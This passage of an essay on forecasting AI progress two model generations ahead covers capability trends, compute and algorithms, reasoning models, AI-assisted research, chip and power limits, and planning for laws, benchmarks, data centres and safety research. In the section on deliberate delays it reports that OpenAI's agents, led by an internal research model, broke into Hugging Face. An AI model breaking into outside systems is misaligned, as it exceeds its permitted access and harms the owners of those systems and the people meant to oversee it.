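All of this takes the trend as given. Ho and colleagues partly explain the trend by separating growth in training computation from better algorithms, which get the same capability from less computation. They estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability has fallen about sixfold each year. If computation had stayed fixed, better algorithms would have added about 0.3 capability units a year. The whole trend is 0.55 units a year, so growth in computation accounts for roughly the other 0.25.

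In their formula, multiplying computation by some factor adds 0.168 times the natural logarithm of that factor to a model's score, so an extra 0.25 units a year implies that computation grew about 4.4-fold a year. The table uses these figures to show how several changes would affect a forecast if they began today. For comparison, GPT-5 scored 1.05 units higher than GPT-4.

| What happens | Gain after 13 months | Gain after 26 months |
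|---|---|---|
| The overall trend continues | 0.60 | 1.19 |
| The faster pace since April 2024 continues | 0.75 | 1.49 |
| The pace returns to what it was before April 2024 | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| Algorithms improve twice as fast | 0.92 | 1.84 |
| Computation only doubles each year | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Computation stops growing | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| All progress halts for six months, then resumes | 0.32 | 0.92 |

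Even in the slowest case, the gain over two generations is about 60% of the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5. But the split between algorithms and computation is very uncertain, because Ho and colleagues could estimate it from only three families of Meta's Llama models. They estimate that algorithms alone add 0.1 to 0.5 units a year. If computation stopped growing entirely and algorithms improved at the lowest of those rates, the gain after 26 months would be only about 0.2 units.

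### Reasoning models

The clearest recent break in the trend came with reasoning models. Developers train them on problems whose answers a computer can check, and reward the chains of reasoning that succeed. Ho and colleagues found that extending the capability trend from the start of September 2024, the month OpenAI released o1-preview, would have slightly underestimated capabilities over the following year. Every model that later set a new record in their data was a reasoning model.

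Comparing GPT-4.5 with o1 gives a sense of how much the new method mattered. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025 as a very large model of the older kind. Ho and colleagues estimate its capability at 2.09, below their estimate of 2.28 for o1, which came out earlier. A forecaster who considered only model size would have expected GPT-4.5 to be more capable.

But Epoch AI dates the 90% acceleration in the top ECI score to April 2024, several months before o1-preview, so reasoning models can't have started it unless the date is wrong. The date could be wrong, since a statistical method can easily misplace a gradual change by a few months. Other improvements may also have contributed. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credited its newest generation to work on pre-training (the first and largest stage of training), reinforcement learning and alignment, but didn't say how much each had added.

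A new method can raise capability once without changing the rate of progress, or it can raise the rate itself. So far, the gain in late 2024 looks more like a change of rate. The 16 ECI points between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra took 13 months, close to the 15 points a year that Epoch measured earlier. If the gain had been a single jump, progress should have slowed by now.

The recent, faster pace of progress could still slow. When a training method is new, companies can increase spending on it very quickly because they start from a small amount. Once the method uses a large share of their chips, that spending can grow only as fast as their chip supply. Problems with checkable answers may also run short, or skill at solving them may carry over poorly to other work. A forecaster who thinks the method will bring few further gains should lower a two-generation forecast towards the old rate.

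However, the chance that another new method will break the trend grows with forecast distance. If changes as large as reasoning models came along at random, once every five years on average, the chance of one would be about 20% within 13 months and 35% within 26. Nobody has enough examples to know the real frequency, but a forecast two generations ahead should allow for a higher chance of a break than a forecast one generation ahead.

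Forecasters might at least be able to detect a break in a trend soon after it begins. Ho and colleagues tested a method for doing this on artificial data. When progress doubled in speed, the method usually detected the change within two or three months at moderate levels of noise. But it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the cases where nothing had changed. If progress really accelerated in one case out of five and the method detected 90% of those accelerations, only about 37% of its alarms would be correct. On the real data, it measured a 1.95-fold acceleration, just below the researchers' twofold threshold, so strictly it would not have raised an alarm.

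### AI that helps to build AI

AI companies already get some help from existing models in building new ones. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a Russian-language news report, says GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI trained with substantial help from earlier models. If this help grows, each generation could arrive sooner or improve more than the last.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, according to ratings by Anthropic's own models. But the company had not seen a sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

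The two findings are compatible for much the same reason as the findings on coding activity and software releases. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to halve the total time to double the pace. Some of that time is spent waiting for experiments to run, and a better programmer can't shorten that wait much without more chips.

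AI's help with research may also compound, since the research improves the AI. Suppose AI adds one unit of progress to research, the improved AI then adds another 0.4 units, and each later round adds 0.4 times as much as the one before. The total approaches 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 units. If each round added at least as much as the last, progress would keep growing until something else limited it. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback was real but not yet self-sustaining.

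A planner shouldn't take much comfort from that. If the multiplier in the example rose from 0.4 to 0.8, the total would triple to five units, even though the feedback still wouldn't sustain itself. A change of that size might go unnoticed in the next model but greatly affect the one after it.

AI help with research therefore raises a two-generation forecast, more for the second generation than for the first, but it is hard to say by how much. The recent trend already includes whatever help AI has given so far, so forecasters should add only the increase they expect in that help. If algorithms improved 50% faster for the next 26 months, the gain in the table would rise from 1.19 units to about 1.52. Anthropic's report gives reason to expect some increase, but not to assume that the pace has already doubled.

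### Chips and power

Growth in computation needs factories, data centres and electricity. Ho and colleagues give a slowdown in this growth as one reason their forecast could prove too high.

If training computation grew 4.4-fold a year, it would grow about 25-fold in 26 months. InfoCity reports that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate data centre in Texas to train GPT-6 Astra. If each chip became three times as productive and training took no longer, a 25-fold increase would require more than 800,000 chips. At 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would draw about 1.25 gigawatts, roughly as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. Companies might manage one such increase, but they couldn't repeat it many times.

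If computation instead only doubled each year, the gain over two generations would fall from 1.19 units to 0.90. Under the formula that converts capability into task time horizon, the time horizon would grow about 28-fold instead of 81-fold. A shortage might also slow the search for better algorithms, because researchers need chips to test their ideas, so the table probably understates how much progress would slow.

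Limits on chips and power lower a forecast, mostly for the second generation. Companies order chips and start building data centres long before they use them, so the supply for the next flagship model is largely settled. A shortfall is more likely for the model after that. These limits are easier to predict than a new training method, though, because anyone can follow construction, power contracts and chip orders. A forecaster may learn more about GPT-8 from these than from GPT-6's test scores.

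### Deliberate delays

Companies can also choose to go slower. OpenAI slowed development of its most advanced models in August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. A Bulgarian news report, Стандарт's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, says the slowdown included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models that OpenAI planned to release. The company said it was ready to slow down again if it couldn't guarantee enough control and safety.

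The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to release in October, because internal safety tests raised concerns.

So far these delays have been short. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* suggested that Astra might be OpenAI's last major release for a while, but the company released GPT-6.2 about 11 weeks later. At 15 ECI points a year, a two-week pause would reduce progress by less than one point and a two-month pause by 2.5. Both are small compared with the 32 points gained over 26 months at that rate. A six-month halt would matter more, and a long halt agreed to by several companies could make most two-generation forecasts far too high.

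Delays lower forecasts, and they may become more common as models become more dangerous. But competition limits how long one company can wait. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November while OpenAI was still dealing with its own problems, so the best model available to the public kept improving.

A company also still has the models it shelves. Стандарт reports that an internal research model, which OpenAI never meant to release, played the main part in the Hugging Face break-in. A business that wants to know which model it can buy in 2028 should move its forecast later to allow for release delays. A government concerned about what AI companies have internally should make a much smaller adjustment, because a company can delay a release and still have the capability.

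## Which decisions need a forecast that far ahead

A forecast two model generations ahead is worth making when it could change a choice that can't wait for the next model. Many decisions don't need one. *When Does an Added Planning Capability Create Operational Value?* (2026) argues that, for companies forecasting customer demand, a better prediction helps only if it changes both a decision that someone can carry out and the result. Whether the choice can wait matters for AI because the next flagship model usually brings much better evidence, and recent flagships have been only about a year apart.

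### What a forecast is worth

Suppose an agency fears that models will have some dangerous ability in about 26 months, two generations from now. Preparing costs 10 and takes so long that the work must start today. If the ability arrives and the agency isn't ready, the damage costs 100. The agency puts the chance of the ability arriving by then at 8%. Doing nothing therefore costs 8 on average, which is less than the cost of preparing, so without a forecast the agency does nothing.

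Suppose a forecaster gives a warning in 70% of the cases where such an ability does arrive, and a false alarm in 30% of the cases where it doesn't. In 1,000 cases like this one, the ability arrives in 80. The forecaster warns of 56 of those and raises 276 false alarms. The agency prepares 332 times, at a cost of 3,320, and is unprepared for 24 arrivals, at a cost of 2,400. The average cost is about 5.7 per case, so the forecast saves about 2.3.

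A forecaster with a hit rate of 55% and a false-alarm rate of 45% would warn correctly 44 times and wrongly 414 times. After a warning, the chance that the ability is coming is 9.6%. Preparing makes sense only if that chance is above 10%, so although the forecast contains some information, it is worth nothing to the agency, which would not prepare either way.

The better forecaster also doesn't help an agency that is already fairly sure. With these costs, a forecast with a 70% hit rate and 30% false alarms changes the agency's choice only if its initial estimate of the chance is between about 5% and 21%. If the estimate is lower, the agency wouldn't prepare even after a warning, and if it is higher, the agency would prepare without one.

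Being able to wait also removes most of the early forecast's value. Suppose evidence from the next model, due in 13 months, has a 95% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate. If the agency can start then and still be ready, the early forecast is worth nothing, because the agency would follow the newer evidence in every case. If starting late prevents only half the damage, the early forecast is worth about 0.3 instead of 2.3.

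Before paying for a forecast, an agency can partly check whether it needs one by writing down what it would do if the forecast were high and what it would do if it were low. If the two plans are the same, it can skip the forecast.

### Software products

In mid-2024 Allen Pike, who works with teams that build products on language models, said they kept asking whether the problem they were working on would still matter when GPT-5 came out. A tool that only tidied up the format of a model's output was probably obsolete already. A team whose product didn't quite work had to choose between trying to gain another 5% and improving the rest of the product while it waited for GPT-5.

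Pike used two interviews to estimate, a year ahead, when GPT-5 would come out. The investor Nat Friedman had said that big new models took about three years, which implied early 2026, and an OpenAI executive's remarks implied December 2025. Pike settled on roughly the end of 2025, about four months later than the actual release in August. That was accurate enough for a team to decide not to stop work and wait.

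He also cites OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who suggests asking whether a company would be excited by a model 100 times better. A company that would be worried has probably built its business on a weakness in current models that won't last. The question works for two generations ahead as well as one, and a company can answer it without predicting dates or listing future abilities.

Most product decisions therefore fail the test for a detailed two-generation forecast, and Cherny's six-month rule suits them well. Founding a company is different because someone who starts one in November 2026 and gives it three years will still be running it when GPT-8 arrives, around November 2028 at OpenAI's recent pace. That founder should at least ask Brockman's question before hiring anyone.

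### Tests of AI

People who build a test for AI have to guess how good models will be when the test is ready and for some time afterwards. Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025 with 50 research-level mathematics problems, which can take experts weeks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The best model at the time solved about 5% of them. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. The tier had lasted 14 months, about one model generation. Epoch was still correcting the problems three months earlier. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says that the June 2026 update dealt with errors in 42% of the whole FrontierMath set.

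In November 2025, a forecaster could have warned anyone planning a replacement that they might have less than a year. Epoch AI (2025) reported that the record had reached 19% by then. Extending the rise from 5% to 19% in a straight line gives 54% by September 2026, and extending it along the S-shaped curve that the ECI uses gives about 91%. Two scores are too few to establish a trend, and each problem was worth two points, so nobody should have trusted the exact figures.

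METR has a similar problem. Only five of its 228 tasks take skilled people 16 hours or longer, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the current tasks. Suppose METR decided to add tasks of up to 160 hours and needed a year to do it. Even if the best models had a time horizon of only 16 hours today, a doubling time of 131 days would take them to about 110 hours by the time the new tasks were ready, leaving very little room below the new 160-hour limit. Timing people on such tasks is also expensive. Having three people attempt each of 50 tasks lasting 160 hours would take 24,000 hours, or about 12 years of one person's work.

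Test builders can partly avoid the forecast by using problems that nobody has solved. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 of the 652 open conjectures on a website devoted to the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each one in the proof-checking language Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, or 3%. A test like this should take longer to become too easy, but nobody knows how much longer, since some of the conjectures may be nearly within reach and others may stay unsolved for decades. Until models solve more of them, the test can't do much to distinguish between models.

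A test also lasts longer if its questions vary widely in difficulty. In the formula behind the ECI, halving a test's slope doubles the time that steadily improving models take to climb from 5% to 95%. A test builder who doubts any forecast of GPT-8 can therefore include a wider range of difficulty, though the score will be less precise at any one level.

People who build tests need a forecast that reaches beyond the next model. If a test takes a year to build and should stay useful for another year, they have to design it for models two years away.

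### Laws

A new Illinois law will require audits of large AI developers, but only from about two model generations after the governor signed it. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* dates the signature to 6 July 2026, when GPT-5 was still OpenAI's latest numbered flagship. When the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, developers must start disclosing their safety practices and reporting significant safety incidents. Large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). If OpenAI keeps to 13 months per generation, GPT-7 will come out about three months before the first audits can begin.

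The act covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million (Cooley, 2026). Legislators can estimate roughly how well such a limit will work over time without predicting what any model will do. If the computation behind leading models grows 4.4-fold a year, it will grow about ninefold in the 18 months between the signature and the first audits, which will push many more models over the limit. If the computation needed for a given capability also falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a model trained with a fifteenth of the limit in January 2028 could match one that needed the full amount when the governor signed. The limit could then cover ordinary models from rich companies while missing efficient ones that are just as dangerous.

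The European Union's AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses a systemic risk. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code expected the rules to cover 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warn that hundreds of models may exceed the limit within a few years, and they urge the European Commission to use its power to change the limit. They also suggest reviewing the code about every two years. Legislators need a much less accurate forecast when officials can change a limit quickly than when changing it takes a new vote.

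Companies that sign the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) agree to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on other companies' estimates. They must justify the result and state their assumptions. The code doesn't specify how many months ahead they must look. Its regular review of a company's safety framework covers only the next 12 months of development and use, which is about one model generation.

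METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a company might make such a forecast, with dates at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. The earliest of those dates is often the one to plan around. In the worked example, preparing makes sense once the chance of the ability passes 10%. Suppose a developer needs 12 months to build its safeguards, and its 10th-percentile date is nine months away and its median date is 24 months away. To be ready by the 10th-percentile date, it should have started three months ago, even though planning around the median would give it another year before it had to start.

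### Data centres and electricity

Companies that build data centres have to look furthest ahead. If OpenAI wanted to train GPT-8 in early 2028 in a new data centre that took two years to build, it had to break ground in early 2026, before GPT-6 came out.

The table compares several lead times with a 13-month model generation. The data centre range comes from Epoch's tracking, as reported by GlobeSt (2026). The figure for power projects comes from Osmonbekov (2026), *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*. The figures for transformers and Northern Virginia come from Electrical Contractor, and the figure for transmission lines comes from Quartz (2026).

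| Project | Lead time | Generations (about) |
|---|---|---|
| Large AI data centre, from construction to operation | Just over 1 year to 3.6 years | 1 to 3 |
| Large transformer, from order to delivery | 2 to 4 years | 2 to 4 |
| US power project, from grid request to operation (median for those opened in 2025) | 5 years | 5 |
| 100-megawatt grid connection in Northern Virginia (average) | 7 years | 6 |
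| Transmission line | 10 years | 9 |

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* says that the biggest AI sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. But Epoch AI counts from when it can see land clearing or construction, or find a permit for it, so the figure leaves out the time a company spends finding a site and applying for power.

Electricity is the harder part. An insurance executive told Osmonbekov that data-centre companies typically ask for a gigawatt within two years, and that she expected 50–60% of projects to miss the schedule their owners hope for. SemiAnalysis, which tracks data centres commercially, thinks reports of mass delays are overstated. Its forecast of what the big cloud companies would build for themselves by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1% in six months. Both could be right, since a project can miss its owner's hoped-for schedule and still meet an outside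 analyst's forecast.

These planners need to predict demand for computing and power, and they have done it badly. North America's grid watchdog projected in 2025 that summer peak demand would grow by 224 gigawatts over ten years, 69% more than it had projected a year before. An industry research institute expects data centres to use between 9% and 17% of US electricity by 2030, up from about 4% in 2023. Planners can't wait for better forecasts, though, because a power project requested today would take until late 2031 at the median pace.

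The sums at stake make even a weak forecast worthwhile. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs about $29 billion. If capital costs 10% a year, leaving a finished site of that size idle for a year wastes $2.9 billion. A $1 million forecast would be worth buying even if it had only a one in 1,000 chance of preventing that loss. Being late is expensive too. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* finds that how soon a data centre gets power affects its returns more than energy prices or tax incentives do.

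Companies and utilities can also reduce how much they need to forecast. Some developers avoid the wait for the grid by generating electricity from gas on site. Others accept connections that the utility can interrupt when power is short. Utilities ask developers for more money in advance, so that the developer bears more of the loss if its forecast was wrong and the data centre never opens.

### Safety research

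AI safety researchers have to choose which problems to study before any model has them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) calls this an evidence dilemma, because researchers have to work on protections before they have clear evidence of the abilities that make them necessary. Google DeepMind's approach, which the paper sets out, relies on approximate continuity, the paper's term for the expectation that general capability won't make large jumps if computing power and research effort rise gradually. Researchers can then test their methods on each new model and catch their mistakes as they go. So Google DeepMind plans for abilities that could plausibly appear over "the next several scales" and leaves the new risks of superintelligence for later.

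This resembles the next-model view over a longer period, but it assumes continuity only relative to inputs, so progress could still speed up in calendar time. At recent rates, training computation grows tenfold in about 19 months. If AI helped companies move twice as fast, that would take about nine and a half months, and a three-year research project would span almost four tenfold increases instead of about two. Shah and colleagues find a runaway acceleration plausible, and they allow for it by favouring protections that a company could put in place quickly.

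In 2023, a common criticism was that AI labs had no plan beyond improvising. The labs trained models to behave well mainly by having people rate their answers. Critics argued that this would stop working once a model's output became too complex for people to judge, and that almost nobody was preparing for that. People could foresee this failure without knowing which model would cause it. Continuity between generations only partly answers the concern, because a method can work on five models in a row and fail on the sixth, and researchers may need longer than one generation to find a replacement.

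Shah and colleagues largely agree with the critics on this point. They don't want to rely on people alone to oversee very capable systems, and they plan to use AI to help people check AI. They are planning beyond the next model, for a type of problem whose timing they don't know.

The forecast of dates was vague but still useful, because it changed what the team chose to work on. They think it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030. Some safety methods might offer stronger and more general guarantees but may not be ready by then, so the team concentrates on methods that fit easily into how companies already train models. If they had been confident that powerful AI would not arrive before 2045, the slower methods would have looked much better.

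A research group does not need a forecast to work on a fault that already shows up in today's models. It can study the fault now and check for it again in each release. A two-generation forecast is worth making when a problem is foreseeable, absent from current models and likely to take years to solve.

### What long-range forecasting costs

Even a forecast that passes the test can cost more than it saves. If one unit in the worked example is $100,000, the forecast saves the agency about $230,000. Three people working on it for a year at $150,000 each would cost $450,000. A project of that size, roughly the scale of *AI 2027*, would lose money for a single agency but pay off if three agencies faced the same choice and shared the forecast.

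False alarms also damage forecasters' credibility, and even useful forecasters raise many of them. In the worked example, acting on every warning saves money even though 276 of the 332 warnings (83%) are false alarms. If officials stop listening after three false alarms in a row, there is a 57% chance that they will stop before the forecaster has been right once. A forecaster can protect against this by saying "about a 17% chance" instead of "this is coming", and by saying in advance that most such warnings will be false alarms. This won't always help, because people tend to remember a warning without its probability.

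Anton Leicht argued in *Powerless Predictions* (May 2025) that forecasts of AI progress were also wasted because hardly anyone turned them into plans, even though they were often right about the direction. In his view, almost nobody between the forecasters and the campaigners and policy staff asked what a given forecast meant for a given policy. He thinks that knowing a bit more about the future is little help in itself, and that forecasts published only to impress outsiders may even help to bring about the race they describe.

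He blames several failures from 2023 and 2024 on this gap. Advocates of AI safety didn't plan for the growing commercial use of AI, which made governments less willing to restrict it. They backed limits based on training computation even though such limits were becoming less precise, and he thinks this contributed to the veto of SB 1047 in California. Some exaggerated how much the models of the time could help criminals, and lost credibility when developers' basic safeguards worked fairly well.

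Leicht thinks planning ahead is worthwhile in AI policy, while agreeing with many policy professionals that in most fields an hour spent reacting to events is worth ten spent preparing for them. AI technology can overtake a proposal while people are still writing it, politicians haven't settled their positions, and the chances to pass anything are brief. Those chances tend to follow an event such as the first major misuse or the first visible loss of jobs, and whoever has a proposal ready then has the advantage.

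Leicht's remedy is for each organisation to bet on one narrow prediction. A group that expects job losses to come first would work with trade unions, hire people who know labour policy and build a reputation on the subject. If something else came first, the group might become almost irrelevant. Leicht accepts that risk because other groups would have made other bets.

In a made-up example, five organisations face five possible events, each equally likely to come first. An organisation that prepares a little for everything has a 10% chance of being ready to lead, whatever happens. One that bets on a single event has a 60% chance if that event comes first and none otherwise. If all five prepare a little for everything, the chance that at least one is ready is 41%. If each bets on a different event, the chance is 60%, but if all five bet on the same event, it is only about 20%. The remedy therefore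 depends on organisations betting on different events, and Leicht himself warns against decisions that all go the same way.

This approach also depends on predicting which event will shock politicians first. That is a question about public behaviour, the kind past forecasters have done worst on, and they predicted politics much less accurately than benchmark scores. Leicht replies that a group only needs to forecast somewhat better than its rivals. That may be enough for a campaign group that can accept losing. A government department can't choose to become obsolete, and would do better to plan for a range of outcomes and set triggers for action.

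### The forecasters' reply

No forecaster seems to have answered Leicht directly, but Sarma and colleagues offer parts of an answer. They concede that forecasting methods are immature, with too few resolved forecasts to check calibration and too few independent checks on influential models, but point out that decision-makers already use these methods. Without forecasts, officials would probably act on worse assumptions. Sarma and colleagues add that making a forecast is useful in itself because it gathers scattered information and clarifies the options for longer-term preparation. This is plausible but hard to test, and a forecaster could claim it after any wrong forecast.

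In late 2025, Epoch AI tried to find out whether its work changes anything by asking readers for specific times when its data had led them to an insight and then to an action. That is the right question, but such a survey mostly collects successes and can't show how many readers learned something and did nothing.

The EU's code, which the Commission published two months after Leicht's essay, is a better answer to him. A company that signs has to put its forecast dates in the same document as the protections it would need at each level of risk. Signatories are now working out how to do this. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that their taskforce discussed ways to make such forecasts and combine them into a view of the whole industry. It could still happen that a company writes down a date to satisfy the code and then ignores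 the date, and the code is too new for anyone to know how often that happens.

Governments are further behind in forecasting AI. The experts who led the drafting of the code praised the staff of the Commission's AI Office but found them constantly working to urgent deadlines. They wrote that it was "nobody's job" to follow the frontier of AI development and consider what it meant for the office's work. They asked the Commission to set up a foresight unit staffed by people with a strong record of technical work on advanced AI.
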